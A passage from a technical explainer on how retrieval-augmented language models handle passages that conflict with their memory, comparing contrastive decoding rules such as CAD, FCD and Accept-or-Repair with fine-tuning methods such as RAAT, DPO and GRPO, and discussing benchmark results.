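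COIECD's result also depends on its alpha setting, which Lee and colleagues tuned to 2 and Yuan and colleagues set to 1. At an alpha of 1, tokens that show no conflict get ordinary decoding. At 2, those tokens get CAD with an alpha of 1, and the rest get CAD with an alpha of 2. Every token therefore gets a strong contrast, which explains why COIECD's row in the first table is nearly the same as CAD's. At an alpha of 1, COIECD gained only 1.9 points on counterfactual passages and 0.2 on ordinary ones.

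An alpha that is safe for one model can be too strong for another. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) breaks down the same baseline runs by model. With alpha at 1, CAD lost 6.2 points on ordinary passages with Llama-3.1-8B but gained about half a point with Mistral-7B. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model outside the main six, it lost 5.6 points. In *Accept or Repair*, CAD lowered OLMo-2-13B's average over both groups from 68.6 to 60.1.

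Halving alpha does not always prevent the loss either. Lee and colleagues retuned the methods for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and set CAD's alpha to 0.5. Across Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Yi-1.5-9B, CAD gained 4.9 points on counterfactual passages and lost 3.4 on ordinary ones. An operator therefore has to tune alpha for each model, using both questions where the passage agrees with the model and questions where it doesn't.

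### Contrasting the instruction and the passage separately

The prompt that CAD subtracts differs from the full prompt in two ways: it has no passage, and it no longer tells the model to use one. Lee, Park and Lim treat these as separate differences with separate strengths. Their method, factorised contrastive decoding (FCD), appeared in November 2026 and uses three streams:

score(y) = log p(y) + a × [log p(y) − log d(y)] + b × [log p(y) − log e(y)]

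Here p(y) comes from the full prompt. For d(y), the prompt keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge. For e(y), the prompt keeps the original instruction but uses a passage from another question. FCD sets a to 1 and b to 0.5, so it contrasts the instruction more strongly than the passage.

Lee, Park and Lim based these strengths on a measurement of how far each replacement lowered the log-probability of the tokens that a model had sampled. Replacing the passage had a larger effect than reversing the instruction, by a median factor of 22. When they used the original passages instead of edited ones for the same questions, the effect of the instruction was 59% smaller and the effect of the passage only 31% smaller. If memory and passage give the same answer, it matters little which one the model follows, so a strong instruction contrast acts mainly where they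 conflict.

FCD gained 7.2 points on counterfactual passages, close to CAD's 7.8. On ordinary passages it gained 0.8 points, while CAD lost 2.1. FCD made 3.7% of correct ordinary answers wrong, compared with 7.1% for CAD. (These counts treat an F1 of 0.5 or more as correct, so they are lower than the exact-match counts in the first table.) FCD is also less sensitive to its settings. With both its strengths doubled, it scored 1.2 points below plain sampling on ordinary passages, while CAD scored 7.7 points below with its strength doubled.

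Lee, Park and Lim also tested passages that lacked the answer, instructing the model to reply "unknown" in that case. FCD raised the share of correct "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%. Its advantage over CAD still needs independent confirmation, since the two studies share a first author and baseline runs.

### Checking the answer before changing it

Lee and colleagues take another route in *Accept or Repair*. Their procedure, Accept-or-Repair (AoR), applies a contrast only to answers that fail a simple text check. For short answers it works like this:

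1. Sample an answer in the ordinary way. If it appears in the passage as an unbroken run of words, return it.
2. Otherwise, sample a second answer without the passage, to find out what the model's memory would say.
3. Generate a replacement with CAD, and if that is not in the passage either, another with Instructive Decoding. Return the first one that is.
4. If both fail, return the first replacement that does not repeat an unsupported answer from memory. If there is none, return the original answer.

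The check ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles. On the basketball question, AoR finds 111 in the passage and stops. On the Irish question, it finds no "1922" in the edited passage and accepts CAD's "1971". The second replacement helps when CAD doesn't change the model's answer. Asked who voices Hiccup in *How to Train Your Dragon 2*, Llama-3.1-8B gave the real actor, Jay Baruchel, although the edited passage named Neal Dahlen. CAD repeated "Jay Baruchel", and Instructive Decoding produced "Neal Dahlen".

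AoR broke only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages. In those cases the passage contained the answer only inside a longer word, such as "Ghana" in "Ghanaian". AoR's check also helps other methods. When Lee and colleagues let CAD replace only the answers that failed the check, CAD's ordinary score rose from 72.6 to 76.0, and its counterfactual score stayed at about 68. Most of CAD's damage therefore comes from changing answers it didn't need to change.

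On NQ-Swap, AoR scored 65.2, barely above the 64.7 of CAD with the strict prompt. Its large counterfactual lead comes from FaithEval, where AoR adds a rule that blocks the option the model would choose from memory if the passage's wording fits another option better. Adding that rule to plain sampling raised FaithEval accuracy from 63.6% to 74.5%. Without the rule, AoR's counterfactual gain falls from 12.5 points to 9.3, slightly below the 9.6 of CAD with the strict prompt.

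AoR's 2.3-point gain on ordinary passages seems to come mostly from how its answers are worded. The gain shrinks to 0.3 points when Qwen2.5-32B judges the meaning of the free-form answers, and the published averages for the other judge, Gemma-4-31B, imply a loss of about 0.3. AoR does little harm on ordinary passages under either judge, while CAD loses 3.8 points under Qwen and 2.7 under Gemma.

Simple text matching worked better than the alternatives that Lee and colleagues tried. These included using the model's confidence in its answer, asking the model whether the passage supported the answer, and using a separate model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. On NQ-Swap, text matching caught 99.5% of the answers that repeated the original, unedited fact, while those three caught 54% to 55%.

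NQ-Swap makes this easy, however, because an answer from memory almost never appears in an edited passage. A real update often gives both the old and new values, as in "the fee rose from $5 to $7", and the check would accept an outdated "$5". Lee and colleagues did look at ordinary passages that happened to contain a wrong answer from the model's memory, and AoR still scored highest on those.

The check also assumes that the passage states the answer in the same words. For example, if the question is how many World Cups Argentina has won and the passage lists only the years 1978, 1986 and 2022, the correct answer "three" fails the check, and a wrong replacement such as "1986" passes. Text matching therefore works well for names, dates and numbers copied from the passage, but poorly when the model has to count, paraphrase or combine facts.

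### Choosing which source to trust

Unlike AoR, which checks a finished answer, No-Worse CAD makes a choice at every token. Tao and Agrawal designed it in April 2026 to prevent what they call neutral regression, where a model replaces a correct answer although the passage gives no good reason to change it. In one of their examples, a model correctly dates the normalisation of US-China relations to January 1, 1979. When given a passage that mentions an announcement in 1978, it answers "1978", with or without CAD.

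No-Worse CAD has two gates. The first uses the no-passage logits if the distributions with and without the passage are similar (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.3) and the most likely token without the passage leads the next most likely by at least 30 percentage points. Otherwise, the second gate uses the with-passage logits if their most likely token leads by at least 5 points. If neither gate applies, the method uses a contrastive rule, CoCoA by default.

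The first gate applies to the invented logits from the tower example, so the answer stays "111". It also applies to the Irish question, where the divergence is about 0.21, so the answer stays "1922" even though the passage gives 1971.

Tao and Agrawal found that the contrastive rule determined only 1% to 2% of tokens across six tests. When they dropped the rule and used the with-passage logits whenever the first gate did not apply, scores on 100 questions from each of four tests stayed within one point of the full method's. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from choosing which source to trust, and that mixing the two sources is rarely necessary.

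That conclusion holds for No-Worse CAD, but not in general. A lead of 5 points is easy to reach, so the design leaves few tokens for the contrast. Choosing a source also cannot help when both streams prefer the wrong answer, as they do with "1922". The contrast can help in such cases, as AoR's results show. Its counterfactual score fell by 6.1 points when Lee and colleagues replaced its contrastive repairs with ordinary resampling.

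Tao and Agrawal report much larger gains for No-Worse CAD than the 0.3 and 0.1 points it achieved in the *Accept or Repair* comparison. Over ten question-answering tests, its exact-match scores were higher than those of ordinary decoding with the passage by an average of 13.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 14.4 on Llama-3.1-70B and 10.4 on Ministral-3-8B.

Different divergence limits do not explain the gap. Lee and colleagues chose a limit of 0.1 by tuning, but the method did worse at Tao and Agrawal's limit of 0.3, losing 0.1 points on counterfactual passages and 0.6 on ordinary ones. Sampling does not explain the gap either, since the gains stayed close to zero with greedy decoding, which Tao and Agrawal used. Lee and colleagues also used CAD instead of CoCoA as the contrastive rule, but in a check on Qwen3-8B, the method applied that rule in at most 0.5% of steps.

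The scoring method explains much more. When Tao and Agrawal had GPT-4o-mini judge the same answers by meaning, the average gains fell to 1.2, 3.9 and 1.2 points. The drop is clearest on their distractor test with Llama-3.1-8B, where exact match rose from 36.2% to 66.0% but the judge's score rose only from 51.3% to 52.2%. Much of the apparent improvement probably came from how the model worded its answers. Lee and colleagues had less to gain from wording, because their prompt asked for a few words at most and F1 gives partial credit.

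The questions also differ. Tao and Agrawal's distractor passages leave out the correct answer, so a method that falls back on the model's memory can score higher on them. They chose their thresholds using questions from three of their ten tests, including the distractor test. In Lee and colleagues' main comparison, the passage always supports the answer counted as correct, so using memory gains little.

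The two teams' results on NQ-Swap still differ. In Tao and Agrawal's tests, GPT-4o-mini's scores for No-Worse CAD were 5 to 8 points above those for ordinary decoding, while Lee and colleagues found a gain of 0.4 in F1. Tao and Agrawal's own check of 100 questions found no gain, with 51% for the full method and 52% for ordinary decoding. The discrepancy may also come from a difference in code, because Lee and colleagues wrote their version from the paper's description.

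### Several passages at once

Retrieved passages may also disagree with each other. CAD compares all of them together with none of them, which gives it no way to tell a good passage from a bad one. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare the passages with each other instead. Their method, DCCD, runs one stream with every passage and one for each passage alone:

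score(y) = all-passages logit + w × (best-passage logit − worst-passage logit)

To rank the passages, DCCD first prompts the model to judge whether each one contains enough information to answer the question, and records the probability of "yes" relative to "no". At every token, it adds to this a measure of how certain the model is about the next word given only that passage. The passages with the highest and lowest totals become the best and the worst. The weight w is the gap between their totals, capped at 1.

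Li and colleagues built a test called DRQA from 568 facts about fictional company business, which no model could know from training. In its smaller version, each question comes with five documents: one correct, one false, one outdated and two irrelevant.

| Model | All passages, ordinary decoding | CAD | DCCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% | 10.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
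| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 15.0% | 15.5% | 20.3% |

CAD made almost no difference, though Li and colleagues ran it at a mild alpha of 0.2. DCCD gained 4 to 5 points, but 1 to 5 points with ten documents per question. On four standard question sets, where the passages conflict less, its gain was often below one point.

Most of DCCD's benefit comes from the yes-or-no question about each document. For Qwen3.5-2B with five documents, ranking by that question alone did as well on DRQA as the full method, while ranking by token certainty alone scored 6.3 points lower. The question's weakness is that a false or outdated document also contains enough information to produce an answer. DCCD can rank irrelevant documents lower, but it has little basis for choosing between two that clearly give conflicting answers. That probably explains why about four in five answers were still wrong.

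The scoring is also strict. In one example, the model replied under ordinary decoding that the documents gave conflicting dates for an incident. The judge marked this wrong because the reply did not commit to an answer, though many users would want to know about the conflict.

### Long answers

Almost all of this evidence comes from answers of a few words. Tao and Agrawal tested longer answers on ToFuEval, a test of dialogue summaries, and ExpertQA, which has detailed answers to questions written by experts. They scored the summaries with AlignScore, which estimates how well the source text supports them, and the ExpertQA answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order.

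| Model | Summaries: ordinary decoding | Summaries: CAD | Expert answers: ordinary decoding | Expert answers: CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 77.4 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.8 | 81.0 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 68.9 | 64.6 | 21.3 | 20.6 |

CAD made the summaries more faithful on both Llama models and less faithful on Ministral. It also lowered the ROUGE-L scores of the expert answers on all three models, which means their wording moved further from the reference. Harmless changes of phrasing can lower ROUGE-L just as factual errors can, so the lower scores don't prove that the answers became less accurate. No-Worse CAD scored above ordinary decoding on both tests with every model, by 0.2 to 4.3 points.

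Lee and colleagues extended AoR to single-sentence answers, but no further. Every word of the sentence must appear somewhere in the passage, apart from function words and words from the question. This version gained 8.4 points on NQ-Swap and 0.7 on ordinary passages. A longer answer could pass the same check and still be wrong, by combining words from the passage into a claim that isn't in it.

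## How does training teach a model to use retrieved text?

In training, engineers give the model questions and passages, score its answers, and adjust its weights to improve the scores. Unlike a decoding rule, this process doesn't specify what to do with a passage. Whether the model learns to follow passages more or resist them more depends on which passages the engineers choose and which answers they reward.

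### Supervised fine-tuning on good and bad passages

For a target answer of n tokens, the SFT loss is

L = −(1/n) × sum of log p(target token)

where each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier target tokens. Each training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the target is the single token "Three", a loss of 0.2 means that the model gives it a probability of 82%, and a loss of 1.0 means 37%.

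If every training passage contains the answer, the model can always succeed by copying, so it never learns when to disregard a passage. To prevent this, RetRobust, the method introduced in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023), pairs each training question with one of three passages, chosen with equal probability: Google's top result, a low-ranked result, or the top result for a different question. The target is always the correct answer, so when the passage is about something else, the model can lower its loss only by answering from memory.

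This training requires only a list of questions with answers and a retriever, because nobody has to label the passages. However, the model can learn to guess, because training still rewards it for producing the answer when neither the passage nor its weights contain it. Yoran and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping single-step questions that a version of GPT-3 could not answer without a passage.

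Researchers trained Llama-2-13B with a mix of top results and bad passages, using 1,000 questions from NQ and smaller sets of multi-step questions. Without training, random passages lowered the model's scores by more than 10 points on average. After training, the model did about as well with random passages as a copy trained and tested without passages. Including bad passages in training helped mainly when the test passages were random. Compared with training on top results only, it added 3.2 points with random passages, 0.4 with low-ranked passages and 0.2 with top results.

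RetRobust never deliberately included false passages. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, did. They made four prompts for each of 4,500 questions. One had only a correct passage, and the others added a distractor, an irrelevant passage, or a passage with a wrong answer swapped in. They then compared several ways of training Llama-2-7B:

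| Training | Average exact match over the four kinds of prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2% |
| SFT, correct passage only | 69.6% |
| SFT, RetRobust mix | 70.9% |
| SFT, all four prompts for every question | 79.7% |
| RAAT | 82.2% |

Using all four prompts raised the score by almost 9 points over the RetRobust mix. Part of the gain probably comes from training on each question four times as often, because the score also rose from 73.8% to 80.2% on prompts with only the correct passage, where there is nothing to resist. Every test prompt also included the correct passage, so these results show that a model can learn to pick the right passage out of two, but not that it can resist a false passage when it is the only one.

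### Penalising uneven performance

RAAT, the method in the last row, changes the loss as well as the data. It computes the SFT loss for all four prompts, trains on the worst one, and adds a penalty for the gap between the worst and the best. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, compare it with a method they call IRM, for invariant risk minimisation, which penalises the variance of the losses instead. For one question with three prompts and losses L1, L2 and L3, the totals are:

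- plain SFT: L1 + L2 + L3
- RAAT: worst loss + w × (worst loss − best loss)²
- IRM: L1 + L2 + L3 + beta × variance of the three losses

Fang and colleagues set w to 0.1. Suppose that on the Argentina question the loss for "Three" is 0.2 with the correct list of wins, 0.6 when the prompt also has the irrelevant match report, and 1.0 when it has the list and the invented report of a fourth title. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 3, or about 0.107. With beta at 1,

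RAAT = 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.8² = 1.064

IRM = 1.8 + 0.107 = 1.907

A second hypothetical model has a loss of 0.6 on all three prompts. The table compares the two models. Its last column gives the derivative of the total with respect to each of the first model's losses, which measures how strongly training pushes that loss down.

| Loss | First model (0.2, 0.6, 1.0) | Second model (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Push on each of the first model's losses |
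|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1, 1, 1 |
| RAAT | 1.064 | 0.6 | −0.16, 0, 1.16 |
| IRM | 1.907 | 1.8 | 0.73, 1, 1.27 |

Plain SFT gives the two models the same loss. RAAT and IRM both give the second a lower loss, although it assigns "Three" a probability of only 55% when the prompt has just the correct list, compared with 82% for the first. A model can reduce either penalty by getting worse on easy prompts. RAAT's push on the easiest prompt is negative, so training slightly raises the loss on that prompt. IRM's push would also be negative in this example if beta were above 3.75.

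The side effect did not visibly hurt RAAT in Fang and colleagues' tests. With only the correct passage in the prompt, RAAT scored 83.1%, almost 3 points more than SFT on all four prompts. Removing the penalty lowered RAAT's average only slightly, from 82.2% to 81.6%. Most of the loss was on prompts with an irrelevant passage, where the score fell from 82.7% to 79.9%, while the score on prompts with a false passage rose slightly. RAAT also trains the model to classify which of the four kinds of prompt it has received, and removing that task lowered the score by another half a point.

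Both methods need more preparation than RetRobust because someone has to sort the passages by kind. RAAT also needs false versions of true passages. Ding and colleagues found that such penalties help newer models much less.

### Training on pairs of answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the target answer but doesn't show the model which wrong answer to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does, because it pairs each preferred answer with a rejected one. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train models to follow passages that contradict their memory.

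They built the training pairs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and chose well-known people and places so that the models would probably know the true answers. One example asks who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The construction has four steps:

1. Take a chain of true facts: Moore is a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III.
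2. Have GPT-4 write a short description of each subject that includes the true fact.
3. Replace the facts in the text, so that Moore becomes a citizen of the United States and its head of state becomes Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.
4. Fill in templates to produce two answers. The "faithful" one reasons through the edited facts and ends with Komšić, and the "stubborn" one reasons through the true facts and ends with Charles III.

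The benchmark built this way, ConFiQA, has 18,000 questions. A third involve one fact, a third a chain of facts with one edited, and a third a chain with every fact edited.

Let f be the change in the log-probability of the faithful answer since training began, and s the change for the stubborn answer. The DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(beta × (f − s)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Before training, f and s are both 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If beta is 0.1, f rises to 2 and s falls to −3, the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. The loss would be the same if f were −1 and s were −6, because it depends only on the gap between f and s. DPO can therefore lower the loss by making the stubborn answer much less likely, even if the faithful one becomes a little less likely too. With a higher beta, the loss levels off at a smaller gap, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

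The preferred answer in these pairs comes from edited facts, so the training rewards faithfulness but not robustness. A model that fully learned this preference would answer "Four" when given the invented report about Argentina.

This table shows how often each model gave the edited passage's answer on the single-fact questions. The prompt in the third column presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion.

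| Model | No fix | "Bob said" prompt | SFT | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Context-DPO clearly performs best, but the same pipeline produced the training and test passages, so the model may have learned patterns specific to them. On NQ questions whose answers were swapped using other researchers' method, Qwen2-7B rose from 54.8% to 92.5% with Context-DPO and to 87.0% with the prompt alone. The comparison also omits CAD, an existing contrastive decoding method with the same goal, so these results can't show whether retraining was worth the effort.

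The SFT column is also surprising, since SFT used the same faithful answers as targets but achieved almost nothing. Bi and colleagues attribute this to a failure to generalise. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, got a different result. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways and tested it on CounterFact, a separate set of edited facts, using only questions the model could answer from memory. Among answers that match either the passage or the model's memory, they measured the share that follow the passage.

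| Training | Follows the passage on CounterFact |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| GRPO, reward for the right answer | 56.9% |
| SFT, no conflicting passages | 58.3% |
| SFT, 78% conflicting passages | 62.0% |
| DPO on ConFiQA pairs | 64.6% |

SFT taught the model to follow conflicting passages, and DPO beat it by less than 3 points. On ConFiQA, whose passages are built like DPO's training data, DPO raised the share from 58.6% to 96.4%, a gain of about 38 points. On other passages, the gain was about 9 points. The SFT and DPO runs used different data and different amounts of it, so the table can't isolate the effect of the loss function.

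Gupta and Gupta also examined what training had changed inside the model. To find a direction in the model's internal state, they averaged the untrained model's activations at one layer when it followed the passage, then subtracted the average when it followed its memory. Subtracting this direction from the trained models' activations as they wrote their answers removed much of the improvement. Compared with subtracting a random direction of the same size, it lowered the share of answers that followed the passage by 28 points for the DPO model and 41 points for an SFT model. Adding the direction to the untrained model recovered 35% of DPO's gain without failing their checks for side effects. Training therefore seems to work largely by strengthening the model's existing preference for the passage, which CAD also tries to do at decoding time.

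### Rewarding the right answer

Reinforcement learning can use simpler data than DPO, because each question needs only a checkable answer, while DPO also needs a rejected one. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) describes how to avoid human labelling by generating short-answer questions that can be marked with a simple rule.

To train with GRPO, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, sample five answers to each question and give each one a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer then gets an advantage:

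advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose that the prompt contains the correct list of Argentina's wins plus a distractor, and the five answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.4, and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. The advantages are

- correct answers: (1 − 0.4) / 0.49 = +1.22
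- wrong answers: (0 − 0.4) / 0.49 = −0.82

Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the three wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the changes small, it stops adjusting an answer's probability once that probability has moved a set fraction in the intended direction, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a frozen reference copy.

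If all five answers are wrong, the rewards and their mean are all 0, so every advantage is 0 and the question teaches the model nothing. Five correct answers have the same effect, but then the model has little left to learn. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a general formula. With k correct answers out of G, the update points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones, and its strength is √(k × (G − k)) / G. For a group of five, that gives:

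| Correct answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the update | 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |

This makes it hard to learn to resist a convincing false passage. Suppose a model is being trained to answer "Three" despite the invented report. If the report misleads the model half the time, only 3% of groups of five contain no correct answer (0.5 to the fifth power). If it misleads the model 95% of the time, 77% of groups contain none, and at 99% the figure is 95%. The model therefore learns least from the passages it most needs to practise on. Larger groups help, but slowly. At a 95% failure rate, 44% of groups of 16 still contain no correct answer.

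*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes one remedy, which is to stop comparing answers with the group's average and give every correct answer a fixed advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. Five answers of "Four" would then all become less likely. On average, this raises the chance that a later group contains a correct answer, although the failed group provides no evidence that "Three" is the right alternative. ReCon instead resumes sampling partway through a failed attempt, and a method called Knowledgeable-R1 uses separate policies for following the passage and for relying on memory.

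Correct samples alone may not be enough, though. In Gupta and Gupta's tests, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's F1 on HotpotQA from 44.2 to 56.3, so the training worked, but it increased passage-following on CounterFact by an average of only 0.6 points over four runs. They then used SFT to make the passage's answer appear in more of the model's samples, but running the same GRPO recipe again added only 0.1 points.

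The choice of reward probably explains part of this. Four of the five GRPO variants trained on ordinary questions, and none of those four directly rewarded choosing the passage over a conflicting memory. The fifth rewarded the edited passage's answer but gained only 0.8 points in a single run. These experiments tested whether a model follows a passage that contradicts its memory, which is the reverse of resisting a false passage. In both cases, though, GRPO learns nothing from a group of sampled answers if none of them is rewarded.

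### Teaching a model when to decline

Training can also reward a model for declining to answer, and then the balance of the training data becomes critical. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, wrote two versions of the passage for each question, one with the necessary information and one without it. The model should answer from the first and decline when given the second, even if it knows the answer.

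Most of the 39 models tested answered too readily. Without its step-by-step thinking mode, Qwen3.6-27B answered 27.9% of the questions whose passage lacked the information and declined 6.4% of those whose passage had it. With thinking turned on, the first rate rose to 56.6% and the second fell to 2.1%.

When Zhang and colleagues trained models with GRPO, more answerable examples improved the answers but also made the models answer more often when they should have declined. More unanswerable examples had the opposite effect, and the models began to decline questions that the passage answered. If the answerable and unanswerable examples came from different sources, models could learn to recognise the source instead of checking whether the passage held the answer. Using each question with two versions of its passage, one with the answer and one without, removes that shortcut.

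### Changing all the weights or a few

SFT, DPO and GRPO determine which direction the weights should move. Engineers also have to choose how many weights to change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them and takes far more memory than running the model, because the usual training algorithm stores several extra numbers for each weight.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer's weights form a matrix W, and LoRA replaces it with

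W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, which makes 131,072 numbers to train, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

LoRA can't make every change that full fine-tuning can, because although B × A has the same dimensions as W, its columns are all combinations of the same 16 columns. This limit may matter little if training mainly strengthens a preference the model already has, as Gupta and Gupta's results suggest. Yoran and colleagues used QLoRA, a variant that also stores the frozen weights at lower precision, and each training run took at most a few hours.

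After training, an operator can add B × A to W permanently, so the model runs at its original speed. Alternatively, the operator can store B × A separately and load it only when needed. For example, a company could load an addition trained for faithfulness when staff ask about its contracts, and leave it out when the same model answers from web pages.

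## When does training help, and when does it do harm?

Fine-tuning a model on retrieved passages usually raises its score on questions like the ones it trained on. The gain is much smaller on other questions, and some training makes a model worse at RAG or at following ordinary instructions. The result also depends on how well the model handled poor passages before training.

### Simple and elaborate recipes

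Ding and colleagues compared eight ways of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Six differ only in the passage that comes with each training question. The other two, RAAT and IRM, penalise uneven performance across passages. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on the same one, using NQ, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and WebQuestions (a smaller set of short factual questions) in turn. Every test prompt contained the retriever's top five passages.

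| Training | Llama-2-7B, average exact match | Llama-3-8B, average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21% | 34.78% |
| Correct passage, dropping questions without one | 35.62% | 41.36% |
| Correct passage if found, otherwise the top result | 39.34% | 46.01% |
| Top result | 41.66% | 49.15% |
| Random choice from the top 20 results | 41.07% | 48.30% |
| Passage retrieved for another question | 39.82% | 45.87% |
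| RetRobust mix | 40.74% | 47.82% |
| RAAT | 40.64% | 44.31% |
| IRM | 46.72% | 46.86% |

On the older model, IRM beat the best simple recipe by 5.1 points. On the newer model, it trailed by 2.3 points because its score hardly changed while the simple recipes gained about 7 points. Three of the 5.1 points come from WebQuestions, whose test set has only 278 questions. The pattern also doesn't hold on Qwen models, where IRM already trailed the best simple recipe on the older Qwen1.5-7B.

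Ding and colleagues summarise the trend with NQ, where they report that the best recipe's relative advantage over the worst fell from 21.87% to 7.90%. The 7.90% compares scores of 44.38% and 41.13%, and it leaves out the weakest recipe, which drops questions without a correct passage. The 21.87% does not follow from the published scores. In percentage points, the NQ gap shrank from 10.7 to 9.2 with the weakest recipe included, and from 6.4 to 3.3 without it.

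Apart from that weakest recipe, the choice of training passage made little difference on either model. Average scores for the other five choices span 2.3 points on Llama-2-7B and 3.3 on Llama-3-8B. The evidence against special penalties is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general rule that passage selection loses its value.

Whether correct or random passages work better for training depends somewhat on model size. On NQ, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 19.3% after training on correct passages and 16.3% after training on random ones. Mistral-7B did better with random passages, at 43.9% against 41.5%. At around 70 billion parameters, the scores differed by no more than about 1.2 points, and neither type of passage was consistently better. Ding and colleagues give no untrained scores for these larger models, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter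 model is worthwhile.

### How much of the gain is answer format?

With random passages, plain fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's average by 13.5 points. Much of this gain seems to have little to do with reading passages, because training on passages retrieved for other questions still raised the average by 11.1 points. Such passages rarely help with the question and give the model almost no practice in finding an answer.

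Ding and colleagues also trained the model on HotpotQA alone and tested it on the other three datasets. This table shows exact match for Llama-3-8B. All the training used random passages.

| Test questions | No training | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 30.0% | 43.4% | 34.1% |
| WebQuestions | 27.0% | 53.2% | 28.7% |
| TriviaQA | 58.8% | 60.6% | 61.9% |

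The average gain from training is 13.8 points when the training data matches the test data and 3.0 points when it doesn't. The corresponding F1 gains are 11.8 and 5.0 points.

Training on short reference answers quickly teaches a model to write "three" instead of "Argentina has won three World Cups", which would get an exact-match score of 0. In an extreme case, Llama-2-7B scored 0.0% exact match but 13.1% F1 on WebQuestions before training, even though the prompt asked for short phrases and gave examples.

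Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. NQ's 79,168 training questions can also teach a model new facts and the level of detail used in the dataset's answers. Scoring the answers by meaning would help separate these effects, but Ding and colleagues report only exact match and F1.

A more lenient score shows a smaller gain. *Assessing “Implicit” Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, so extra words don't lower the score. It used questions from AmbigQA, a cleaned-up version of NQ. Training on correct passages raised Llama-2-7B's score with a correct passage from 68.4% to 78.1%, while Llama-2-13B's barely changed, from 81.0% to 80.0%. In Ding's tests, Llama-2-7B's exact match on NQ rose from 1.2% to 36.5%. The two studies used different passages, but the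 gap between their gains is large enough to suggest that the stricter score exaggerates what the model learned.

### Training only on good passages

Shen and colleagues tested how models fine-tuned for RAG respond to a bad passage. They used five open chat models from 2023 and five datasets, with about 3,000 training questions and 200 test questions from each dataset. Each bad passage was a distractor, the one among the retriever's top ten results that contained the fewest words from the answer. They instructed the models to use their own knowledge if the passage didn't help.

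This table shows scores on AmbigQA when the prompt contained a distractor.

| Model | No training | Trained on correct passages | Trained on half correct, half distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 22.2% | 10.1% | 31.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 30.0% | 19.0% | 44.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 53.3% | 20.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.5% | 11.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 41.2% | 15.9% | 43.1% |

Training only on correct passages seriously hurt performance on these questions, because it taught the models to copy from any passage. Mixing distractors into the training data repaired the damage. When the prompt contained a correct passage, this lowered scores only slightly, if at all, with changes between −3.2 and +1.4 points compared with training on correct passages alone.

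But compared with no training at all, mixed training clearly helped only the two smaller Vicuna models. Llama-2-13B gained about 2 points and Vicuna-33B gained nothing. With 200 test questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Shen and colleagues conclude that noisy training data makes models more robust, which is true of models that would be fine-tuned anyway. For the stronger models in this test, most of the benefit was avoiding harm from the fine-tuning itself.

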